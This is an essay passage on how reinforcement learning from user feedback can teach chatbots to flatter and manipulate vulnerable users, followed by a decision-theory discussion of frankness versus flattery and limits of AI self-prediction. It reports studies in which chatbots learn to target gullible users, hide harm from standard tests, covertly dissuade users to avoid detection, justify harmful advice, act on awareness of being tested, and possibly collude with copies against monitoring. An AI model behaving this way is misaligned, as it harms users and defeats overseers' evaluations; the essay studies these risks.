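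The chatbot could learn whom to target even when the notes did not say that anyone was gullible. In later tests, half of the users were vulnerable, and the researchers varied the clues that identified them. When the only clue was whether a user liked red or blue, the chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had from the original notes. In another version, both groups started with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

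A developer who checked average behaviour could easily miss this. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, even chatbots trained entirely on vulnerable users often scored about the same as the original model. When 2% of the users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ at all.

### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into every round. Even when safety data made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests, which made the chatbot look safer than it was.

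They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale of harm, and a fourth version used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that it had made a booking, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. That is harder to detect, because users who were lied to will find out when they arrive at the hotel, but users who were persuaded to stay at home may never suspect anything.

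In the booking and advice settings, the filter missed subtle nudges. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

The researchers also asked a chatbot trained in the therapy setting to write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the chatbot nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so it is weak evidence of intent to manipulate. The result does suggest that a developer who reads the reasoning may find a well-meant justification instead of a warning.

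### What simulated users cannot show

The experiment shows that this kind of training can find and exploit a weakness in its feedback, but not how common such weaknesses are in real people, because the researchers wrote them into the simulation. Real booking tools usually work, and people who take up smoking or gambling do not reliably return happy about it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that a small minority of such users would be enough for a chatbot to learn the harmful behavior. That is a fair answer for the therapy setting, where they tested it, but the 2% result still depends on vulnerable users who consistently reward harm and give the chatbot some way to identify them.

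The simulation also rated every conversation, whereas most real users never rate anything. Each simulated user existed for only one or two exchanges, too short a time to regret the advice, warn friends or lose trust in the chatbot over several months. The simulation therefore leaves out the delayed consequences that make clickbait a bad long-term strategy, as well as slow changes in what a person wants. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training became unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two.

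### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that resembled this experiment in some respects. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 25. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

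Like OpenAI's earlier updates, this one used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, but it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that the model's memory of past conversations can sometimes make sycophancy worse.

OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. The trial was not an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that had helped cause the problem. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before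 each release and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when trial results are good.

OpenAI said in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people grow tired of, for the same reason that a longer horizon discourages clickbait. It would not help with someone like Bob, whose long-term satisfaction is high because the system has changed him.

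OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the episode does not establish how much the ratings contributed. A trial at Meta isolated the effect of user approval more cleanly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to a predicted "Love" reaction, a heart that users attach to about 0.1% of messages. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

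A small weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% compared with the version that gave them no weight, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly. Its scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. When the researchers pushed the training too far, the chatbot began ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often give hearts when they say goodbye. The model that predicted hearts also tended to give lower scores to justified refusals. Han and colleagues did not measure whether any user was worse off, but their trial confirms that training on real people's reactions can increase approval while making a chatbot less helpful.

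### Flattery and manipulation in deployed models

Flattery may have less effect on people's decisions than these cases suggest. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* studied 1,500 people making choices in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, among people who used the chatbot, the choices of those who had leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than among people who didn't. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to move these choices further apart.

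A more sycophantic version of the chatbot brought people together less, but it did not drive them further apart than having no chatbot. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable. A comparison with 102 other models showed no trend towards more flattery over time. If most users are like these participants, a company that maximised satisfaction would have little reason to increase flattery for everyone.

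That leaves open what happens to a minority. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgement or lead her to act against her values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Signs of severe vulnerability, such as a personal crisis, appeared in about one in 300. That is well below the 2% in the therapy experiment, though a person in crisis will not necessarily reward bad advice.

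In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also found that a preference model, which scores a chatbot's replies during training, sometimes gave a higher score to the riskier reply, even though its developers had trained it to reward honesty and harmlessness. Risky conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of people who gave ratings may also have changed.

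These findings are compatible with the experiment on choices. Its participants were deciding about money, forecasts and public policy, whereas the risky conversations with Claude were mostly about relationships, lifestyle and health. People may dislike extra flattery when they want a correct answer but welcome it when they want support. If so, an average across all users would mask the conversations in which users most approve of flattery, just as the average in the simulation masked the vulnerable 2%.

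Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested whether a deployed model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, could manipulate people. The study had 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. The model had a hidden goal of moving people towards one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. The researchers told it to use manipulative techniques in one condition, and in another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards. The model could change both what people believed and what they did, including with their money, though the results differed between topics and countries.

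How often the model used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict how much people changed. A developer who counts these techniques in a chatbot's messages may so misjudge its effect, and training that reduces the count may not reduce the effect. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) reports a similar experiment with GPT-4o, in which 1,035 people rated their beliefs before and after a manipulative conversation. The ratings moved by about 16 points on average, and a smaller test with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same result. Nobody followed up with the participants, so the change may have faded within a day.

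There is still little evidence that chatbots change what people want, as well as what they believe or decide. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a chatbot that affirms users' views with a neutral one, and found that affirmation made dealing with other people less appealing over time. This finding is closer to Bob's situation than anything in the simulations. Someone who finds her friends more tiring may use the chatbot more often and rate it more highly, and training a system on her ratings would reward it for this.

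Sharma and colleagues found that some users sent personal messages Claude had written for them and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Because these users had thought the messages good enough to send, training on ratings collected when they sent them would probably have led the model to write more such messages, while training on ratings collected a week later would have led it to write fewer.

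## How should an agent choose when users anticipate its choice?

The simulated users in the therapy experiment did not anticipate the flattery. Real users often do, and they can protect themselves by telling an assistant less. Suppose Maya wants comments on her statistics project. If she expects a frank answer, she will admit that she guessed at half the method, which is what the assistant most needs to know. If she expects praise whatever she sends, she won't bother to mention it. She forms this expectation before the assistant replies, so the reply can't change what she told it. Philosophers have disagreed since 1969 about how a rational agent should choose when someone has already predicted its choice.

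### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

In 1969, Robert Nozick published *Newcomb's problem*. A player sees two boxes. Box A holds $1,000, and box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take box B alone or both boxes. A predictor who is nearly always right has already put the million in box B if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. Naito and Shirado's box game was a small version of this problem.

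Taking both boxes seems right because their contents can no longer change, so the player gets $1,000 more than she would by taking only box B. But people who take only box B nearly always get $1,000,000, and people who take both nearly always get $1,000. If the predictor is right with probability p, taking one box brings 1,000,000p dollars on average, and taking both brings 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p). Taking one box has the higher average whenever p is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

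In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett quotes a version of Newcomb's problem in which a psychologist offers someone a thousand-dollar bill. The psychologist explains that last Friday he deposited a million dollars in her bank account if he expected her to refuse the bill. He has been right about 199 of the last 200 people, using only facts about their past and no supernatural powers.

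The *twin prisoner's dilemma* replaces the predictor with a copy of the player. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. But if the players are exact copies with the same information, they will choose alike, so they will get either 2 each or 1 each.

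For people, this problem was long a philosophical curiosity. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that AI agents may really face it, because many run on the same few models.

### Three theories of rational choice

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. Barnett writes the expected utility of an act a as

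EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | do(a)) · U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the value of an outcome, and Cr is the agent's degree of belief. The term do(a) means that the agent imagines setting its act to a and working out the effects, while everything the act does not cause stays as it was. The predictor's forecast stays as it was, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. It also recommends defecting against a copy.

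Critics of causal decision theory ask its defenders "why ain'cha rich?", a question the philosopher David Lewis used as a title. Defenders usually answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a rational player can do nothing about it once the predictor has filled the boxes. Wolfgang Spohn had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, but in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) he writes that this answer had come to sound "self-pitying" to him.

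Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent should choose the act it would most like to learn it had performed. In the formula, a replaces do(a), so the agent updates all its beliefs, including those about the past, as if it had learned that it did a. EDT therefore recommends taking one box, because that would be good news about what the predictor put in it, and cooperating with a copy, because that would be good news about what the copy will do.

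Opponents object that this is managing the news instead of outcomes. A case called XOR blackmail, which appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, illustrates the objection. A scandal would cost an agent $150 million. A perfect predictor who knows whether the scandal is coming sends a letter demanding $100 million only if exactly one of two things is true: the scandal is coming, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. An agent that gets the letter and pays can therefore be sure there is no scandal. EDT recommends paying, because losing $100 million is better news than losing $150 million.

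Paying does not prevent the scandal, though. If the probability of a scandal is 1%, an agent that always refuses loses $1.5 million on average. An agent that always pays loses the same amount to scandals, plus $100 million in the 99% of cases where there is no scandal and the letter arrives.

An older objection to EDT involves a hypothetical gene that causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. Under EDT, it seems a person should not smoke, because smoking is evidence of the gene. Defenders of EDT reply that a person who already feels the desire learns nothing more about her genes by smoking. Spohn describes how Ellery Eells used similar reasoning to argue for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so this defence can undo the one-box result that made EDT attractive.

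Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed *functional decision theory* (FDT) in 2017. An FDT agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that would have the best results, given that the function returns the same output wherever anyone evaluates it. A copy of the agent evaluates the same function, and so does a predictor who works through the agent's reasoning, but a gene does not. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a LessWrong post, explains that EDT considers any correlation between act and outcome, while FDT considers only correlations that run through the agent's decision procedure.

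The philosopher Will MacAskill devised a case against FDT in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but the agent can see a bomb in it that will kill anyone who takes that box. A predictor put the bomb there because he expected the agent to choose the right-hand box, and he makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. FDT recommends the left-hand box, since agents disposed to take it almost always find no bomb and save $100. Defenders of FDT say this is an excellent disposition to have, but critics reply that this agent can already see the bomb and will die if it takes the left-hand box.

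There is also no agreed way to calculate what FDT recommends. The agent has to work out what would be true if its function returned a different output from the one it actually returns. For a fixed function, a different output is logically impossible, much like 7 not being prime.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take box B | Take box B |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
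| Smoking gene | Smoke | Disputed | Smoke |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Visible bomb | Pay $100 | Pay $100 | Take the bomb |

### Frankness or flattery

Maya's assistant faces a similar choice. Suppose its score is the quality of its help plus a small bonus for pleasing her. If she expects frankness, she tells the assistant about her situation, which adds 10 to the quality of its help. Flattery adds 1 to the score whether or not she does. Suppose, for now, that the assistant must choose its tone before it reads her message.

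| | Maya expects frankness and discloses | Maya expects flattery and holds back |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant is frank | 10 | 0 |
| The assistant flatters | 11 | 1 |

CDT recommends flattery, which scores 1 more in both columns. For EDT, the answer depends on how well Maya predicts the assistant. Let r be the probability that she predicts it correctly, whichever tone it chooses. If the assistant is frank, she discloses with probability r, so its expected score is 10r. If it flatters, she discloses only when she is wrong, so its expected score is 10(1 − r) + 1. EDT therefore recommends frankness when

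10r > 10(1 − r) + 1,

which means when r is above 0.55. If Maya is right nine times in ten, a frank assistant can expect 9 and a flattering one can expect 2.

FDT's answer depends on why Maya predicts so well. If she has worked out how the assistant reasons, or has watched copies of it choose, her prediction depends on the same function as the choice, and FDT recommends the same choice as EDT. But suppose anxious students tend to expect flattery, and their anxious wording tends to make the assistant flatter them. Maya's expectation would then match the assistant's tone because her anxiety affects both, even though her expectation doesn't depend on how the assistant reasons. This correlation is like the one between smoking and cancer, and an assistant following FDT would ignore it.

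In most real conversations, the assistant reads the user's message before it replies. If it can see that Maya has disclosed, frankness scores 10 and flattery scores 11, and EDT recommends flattery too, because the assistant's choice is no longer evidence about whether she trusts it. FDT still recommends frankness, because Maya's decision to disclose depended on what she thought the assistant would do afterwards. The well-known case of Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. A driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him on reaching town, when paying no longer benefits the traveller. A comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* lists the case among the few kinds of test question on which ordinary EDT and FDT give different answers.

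### When Maya comes back

These disagreements shrink once users learn from experience. If flattery today makes Maya hold back tomorrow, the loss is an ordinary causal effect, and CDT includes it. Suppose that after each conversation there is a probability δ that she will return, and that she stops disclosing for good once she has noticed flattery. The assistant gains 1 by flattering her now. In each later conversation it gets 1 instead of 10, a loss of 9. The expected number of later conversations is δ/(1 − δ), so CDT recommends frankness when

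9δ/(1 − δ) > 1,

which means when δ is above 0.1. A chance of more than one in ten that she will come back is enough.

Game theorists proved related results for the prisoner's dilemma in the 1970s and 1980s. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) explains that a sufficiently patient player can do best through mutual cooperation if the game continues indefinitely.

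Reputation gives the assistant less reason to be frank if Maya seldom notices flattery. If she notices it one time in twenty, the expected loss from flattering her is one-twentieth as large, and δ has to be above 0.69 before CDT recommends frankness. Reputation also matters only if the assistant cares about later conversations. A myopic assistant, of the kind Hudson and Treutlein hoped for, would have no incentive to shift Maya's preferences gradually, but also no reason to protect its reputation with her.

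### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Maya may also have formed her expectations before her first conversation, from what she had heard about the assistant's policy. Suppose the developer chooses that policy before she hears anything. A frank policy then causes her to disclose with probability r, and a flattering one with probability 1 − r. The expected scores are 10r and 10(1 − r) + 1, as in EDT's calculation, but this time the choice helps to cause the expectation. A developer who accepts CDT should therefore choose a frank policy whenever r is above 0.55, and may want to publish it as a written rule.

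The policy is useful only if the assistant keeps to it after Maya has disclosed. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which Spohn discusses alongside Newcomb's problem, shows why that is difficult. A scientist offers a woman $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day that would make her ill for a few hours. A brain scanner reads her intention at midnight, and the money doesn't depend on whether she drinks. She knows in advance that by noon she will have no reason to drink, so it seems she cannot intend to.

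Spohn's solution is to separate the decision from the act. A real decision made before midnight includes a refusal to reconsider, and it causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Under CDT, the agent should then decide to drink, because the decision causes the reward. Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If the predictor detected an earlier commitment to take one box, that commitment caused the million to be there, so a causal decision theorist should have made the commitment. Spohn's reasoning is still causal rather than evidential. He thinks the person with the gene should smoke, since her decision doesn't cause cancer.

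The player in Newcomb's problem usually hears about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. On Spohn's account, she must therefore have been committed to taking one box all along, without having considered the question. Spohn admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account. It is less strange for an AI model, because training disposes the model to be frank or to flatter before it meets any users. That disposition causes both its reputation and its replies. But the developer chose the training, so Spohn's advice applies more directly to the developer than to the assistant.

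Barnett proposes a policy-based version of CDT for the agent itself. The agent evaluates the causal effects of whole policies, including their effects on anyone who predicts or simulates it, and then does what the best policy prescribes. Barnett thinks this matters more for AI systems than for people, because an AI is much more likely to have copies and to have source code that others can read. The drawback is that the agent must sometimes ignore what it has observed. Barnett argues that this is an advantage when an agent needs to give reliable assurances, as Maya's assistant does. In other cases it can look more like knowingly choosing a harmful option, such as walking up to a visible bomb.

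### Do real users create the remaining cases?

CDT still recommends flattery when an assistant makes a new choice in each conversation and its reply won't affect any later conversation it cares about. EDT and FDT recommend a different choice only if Maya's expectation also varies with that particular choice.

This could happen, since many people ask an assistant about a serious matter only once, and some flattery is too subtle to notice. Users may still know roughly what to expect because they have heard from friends or used other copies of the same assistant. They don't have to be good judges of character, since an accuracy of 0.55 is barely better than guessing.

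But the calculation requires Maya to be right at rate r whichever tone the assistant chooses, which is more demanding than being right at that rate overall. Suppose nine in ten replies are frank and users always expect frankness. They are right 90% of the time, but they would have disclosed just as much to a flatterer, so EDT recommends flattery. In Maya's case, EDT recommends frankness only if her probability of disclosing is more than 0.1 higher when the assistant will be frank than when it will flatter. The unvarying script in Naito and Shirado's repeated game was right more than half the time, although the corresponding difference was zero.

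Users mostly predict an assistant's general habits, so Maya's forecast would have been the same even if the assistant had made an exception today. An assistant that knows its own habits can also take them into account before it chooses, and today's choice may then give it very little more evidence of what she expects. This is the same argument as the defence of smoking, and it assumes that an agent can sensibly assign probabilities to its own acts while it is still deciding.

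The second set of reasons seems stronger for human users. People rarely know enough about an assistant to foresee a single departure from its habits, and when they do foresee its habits, a causal argument about policies already supports frankness. Software is more likely to foresee such a departure. Maya might let her own AI agent decide how much to tell the assistant. If both run on the same model, her agent could predict the assistant's choice by considering what it would do itself, which would be close to the twin prisoner's dilemma.

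### Many copies and replayed conversations

Copies also complicate the argument from reputation. Suppose a million copies of the assistant each hold one conversation today, and tomorrow each of a million users will disclose with a probability equal to the share of today's conversations that were frank. If one copy flatters, it lowers each user's chance of disclosing by one in a million. Across all the users, this reduces the expected help by 10, while the flattery adds 1. So even though the effect on each user is tiny, under CDT a copy that cares about how much help everyone gets should still be frank.

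A copy that cares only about its own conversation gains 1 and loses nothing. If every copy reasons this way, users stop disclosing, and each later conversation is worth 1 instead of 10. The million copies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Provided that each copy's reputation depends on what the others do, EDT and FDT can recommend frankness even to these self-interested copies, because the others will probably make the same choice.

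The result therefore depends on what an assistant considers itself to be. *The Artificial Self* (Kulveit et al., 2026) lists several coherent answers, including a single conversation, the model's weights, a persona, and all the copies now running. It also reports that changing which of these identities an AI is told to adopt could affect its behaviour as much as changing its goals.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe how being reset weakens an AI's position. Suppose a user tries to manipulate an assistant into revealing something sensitive. A person in its place could refuse and explain her suspicions. If the assistant does so, the user learns what gave him away, returns the conversation to an earlier point, and tries something else on a version that doesn't remember the first attempt. They conclude that an AI in this position should reveal less in each exchange and rely more on fixed policies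 than on justifying each decision.

A simple calculation supports this advice. If an assistant gives in on 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a user who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A rule that works nine times out of ten therefore offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. But the advice has a drawback for honest users, who often benefit from knowing why an assistant refused.

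Honest users can replay conversations too. Maya might first send an invented project, see whether the assistant is frank about its flaws, and disclose her real situation only if it is. Suppose the assistant can't tell a trial from the real conversation and assigns probability t to this being a trial. Frankness then causes a later gain of 10 with probability t, while flattery brings 1 for certain. If the assistant cares about the later conversation, causal decision theory (CDT) recommends frankness whenever t is above 0.1. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who works by simulating the agent can give a causal decision theorist the same reason to take one box, since she might be the simulation.

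### How language models reason about these problems

DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on Newcomb-like problems, tests separately whether models understand these theories and which theory they prefer. According to Epoch AI, 407 of the questions test understanding and have objectively correct answers, and random guessing would score 40% on them. Another 130 test preference by asking what an agent should do where the theories disagree, so they have no agreed answers. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the understanding questions correctly. This score indicates that models at this level know what each theory recommends.

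When Anthropic ran the test on its own recent models, those that understood the theories better also agreed more often with EDT. Both understanding and agreement rose when a model spent longer reasoning. But EDT and FDT give the same answer to most of the questions, so Anthropic looked more closely at 102 answers in which Claude Mythos 5 had worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose FDT's answer ten times. This pattern fits a preference for FDT better than a preference for EDT.

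It could also be a preference for the answer the examiner wants. On the XOR blackmail question, Mythos 5 recognised the problem, named the Yudkowsky and Soares paper it came from, and noted which answer the paper defends before giving that answer. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced the result.

The LessWrong post describes an informal test of seven chatbots in early 2026, with only a prompt or two for each. All seven took one box. When the author reduced the prize in box B from $1,000,000 to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. Switching can be principled, though the post suggests that the models that switched were not reasoning from principle. DeepSeek assumed a predictor who is right 99% of the time, which makes one box worth about $991 on average and two boxes about $1,010. With these numbers, EDT recommends two boxes, and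 so does FDT if the predictor works by following the agent's reasoning. They favor one box only if the predictor's accuracy is above about 99.95%. Grok did the same calculation as DeepSeek and still took one box.

Kundu and colleagues tested models' choices in a game, which are closer to behaviour than answers to questions about theory. They had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often because it treated the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it could not influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its games, and never cooperated at higher similarity levels. Each result comes from only ten samples, so small differences mean little.

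A simple model by Kundu and colleagues explains why a switch might happen. Suppose that when one player changes its strategy, the other makes the same change with probability b and otherwise stays put. With the payoffs given earlier, two cooperating players get 2 each. A player who considers defecting expects

b · 1 + (1 − b) · 3 = 3 − 2b,

which is less than 2 when b is above ½. Cooperation is then stable. This is a description of how many of the models reasoned, and Kundu and colleagues do not claim that it is how a rational agent should reason. A causal decision theorist would reject it, since the other player's change is not an effect of her own.

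The models were much worse at judging whether a similarity score meant anything. In some games, Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated anyway. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B usually recognised the score as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. An agent that trusts such a score could lose badly to someone who invents one. Genuine similarity also poses risks for users, because similar agents might collude against them. Anthropic adds that models may be harder to use as monitors of one another if they can cooperate with their copies without communicating.

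None of these tests involved a person deciding how much to tell an assistant, and the theory a model states may not determine how it treats such a person. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning could push models towards CDT, because many of its methods select actions that cause high reward. Suppose developers sample many answers to the twin prisoner's dilemma from one model, score each against the others, and reinforce those that beat the average. Whenever the sample contains both cooperators and defectors, the defectors beat the average, since they meet nearly the same opponents as the cooperators and get more from them. Cooperation therefore dies out, although a sample of only cooperators would score higher than a sample of only defectors. Other methods can have the opposite effect. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agent kept cooperating with its past self because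 cooperation was correlated with high rewards.

Training on users' ratings could favour flattery for the same reason as in the sampled game. When developers compare frank and flattering replies to the same message, Maya has already decided what to disclose, so the flattering reply scores 1 more. If she and other users later become guarded, both kinds of reply score 10 less, so flattery still scores 1 more. An assistant trained this way could learn to flatter and still argue for FDT when asked about Newcomb's problem.

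## Can an agent hold an accurate model of itself?

An assistant that argues for frankness when asked and then flatters its users has an inaccurate model of itself. Better training might fix that, but some obstacles to self-knowledge are logical and would affect even an agent with unlimited data and computing power. They arise because an agent's model of itself is part of what the model has to describe. When the agent revises its prediction of what it will do, it may also change what it does.

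### A regress of models

Maya's expectations of the assistant may depend on how she thinks it predicts her, so each may be modelling the other. Suppose the assistant wants her to believe that her chance is 0.6, whatever the evidence. If she takes forecasts at face value, it should announce 0.6. If she expects it to add 0.1, it has to announce 0.7, and if she expects it to add 0.2, it has to announce 0.8. The announcements stop rising only at 1, the highest forecast it can give. At that point the forecast is useless to Maya, because she knows the assistant would announce 1 whatever it had found out.

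Programs that simulate each other may never finish. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes two programs that have each other's source code. Each runs the other to predict what it will do, but every run starts another run, so neither program ever acts.

A trained neural network avoids this loop because it doesn't simulate anyone. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a network trained on records of agents who were predicting one another always returns a prediction. It can also reason explicitly through a few levels of "she thinks that I think". This extra computation may improve an imperfect prediction, but it gives the network no new information about the user. The loop therefore doesn't stop an agent from making a prediction, but whether any prediction would be correct remains an open question.

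### Doing the opposite

A program can be written to ask for a prediction of its own output and then do the opposite, answering "no" if the prediction is "yes" and "yes" if it is "no". No definite prediction given to this program is correct, however much computing power the predictor has. Logicians call this kind of construction *diagonalisation*. An assistant would be in the same position if its developers told it to keep its tone fresh by doing whatever it least expected to do.

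Ordinary competition can create the same problem. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly. If the first is going to choose heads, the second will choose tails, but the first will foresee this and choose tails too. Every pair of choices gives one player a reason to switch.

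A forecaster faced the same problem with the students who reacted to a threshold, because every forecast became false once they heard it. In the diagonal case, the same program makes the forecast and acts against it.

### The five-and-ten problem

Self-knowledge can also mislead an agent that isn't trying to defy anything. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that wants only money and can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. The agent knows its own source code and the code of its small universe, which pays it whatever it takes. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

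This looks safe, because it seems that no such proof could exist. But an agent that searches for long enough will always take the five. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic published in 1955. If a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement P would make P true, then the system can prove P itself. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". The argument then runs as follows:

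1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent will eventually find it.
2. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent then takes the five.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the ten. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so "if I take the ten I get 0" is true as well.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's own proof system can establish this by going through steps 1 to 4.
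6. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

This reasoning is logically valid. The agent's statement about what follows if it takes the ten is true, but only because the agent won't take it. More thinking doesn't help, since the agent finds the proof by searching longer. Experience doesn't help either, because the agent never takes the ten and so never sees what it would have received.

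Demski and Garrabrant admit that their example is slightly rigged, because the program treats the two bills differently. They also consider an agent that acts on the first proof it finds, whichever bill that proof supports taking. This agent's choice depends on the order in which it searches for proofs.

Agents that use probabilities instead of proofs have a related problem. The probability of an outcome B given an act A is

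P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A).

If the agent is certain that it won't do A, both numbers on the right are zero and the expression is undefined. An assistant certain that it would flatter Maya could not use this formula to predict what would happen if it were frank.

### Can someone predict a choice while making it?

One remedy is to stop the agent from assigning probabilities to its options while it is choosing among them. Philosophers proposed this for people long before anyone applied it to software. Wolfgang Spohn argued in the 1970s that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the agent's own acts. Isaac Levi defended the same view with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction."

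One of their arguments concerns betting. Asking what odds someone would accept on an event is a common way to measure how likely she thinks it is. Suppose someone offers Maya $100 if she does tonight's exercises. She can accept, do the exercises and collect the money. Her willingness to bet shows what she is prepared to do for $100, but little about how likely she thought she was to do them before the offer.

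Levi's other argument concerns rationality. Suppose an agent is sure that she will choose rationally and has worked out which of her options is best. She can then be sure that she won't take the others. But an option she is certain not to take is no longer open to her, so she has nothing left to choose between and no use for a theory of choice.

James M. Joyce and Alan Hájek both hold that a deliberating agent can have beliefs about what she will do. Joyce says these beliefs are unusual because they can help to make themselves true. If deciding to do her exercises settles whether she will do them, she doesn't need to gather evidence that she will. One objection is that bets can't measure such beliefs, because a bet can change the act. Hájek replies that such a bet is a poor measure of her belief, but she may still have had a degree of belief before anyone offered it. Someone can also assign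 probabilities to other people's choices and to her own choices next week, so it would be odd if she couldn't do the same for the choice in front of her.

The arguments against self-prediction are strongest when the agent is certain what it will do. If the agent gives every option some probability, however small, the division by zero disappears and its options stay open in Levi's sense. *On decision-prediction fixed points*, an informal online post, suggests that predicting oneself well enough amounts to deciding. A commenter objected that he could know exactly what a chess program would do and still ask what would happen if it made another move. The post's author replied that a perfectly informed reasoner could not do this without contradiction.

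The two sides may also have different tasks in mind. To choose today's tone, the assistant needs to know the likely effects of each tone, and it can compare these without predicting which tone it will choose. To plan a ten-week course, it has to predict its own choices in later weeks, because those choices affect whether today's lesson is worth giving.

### Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

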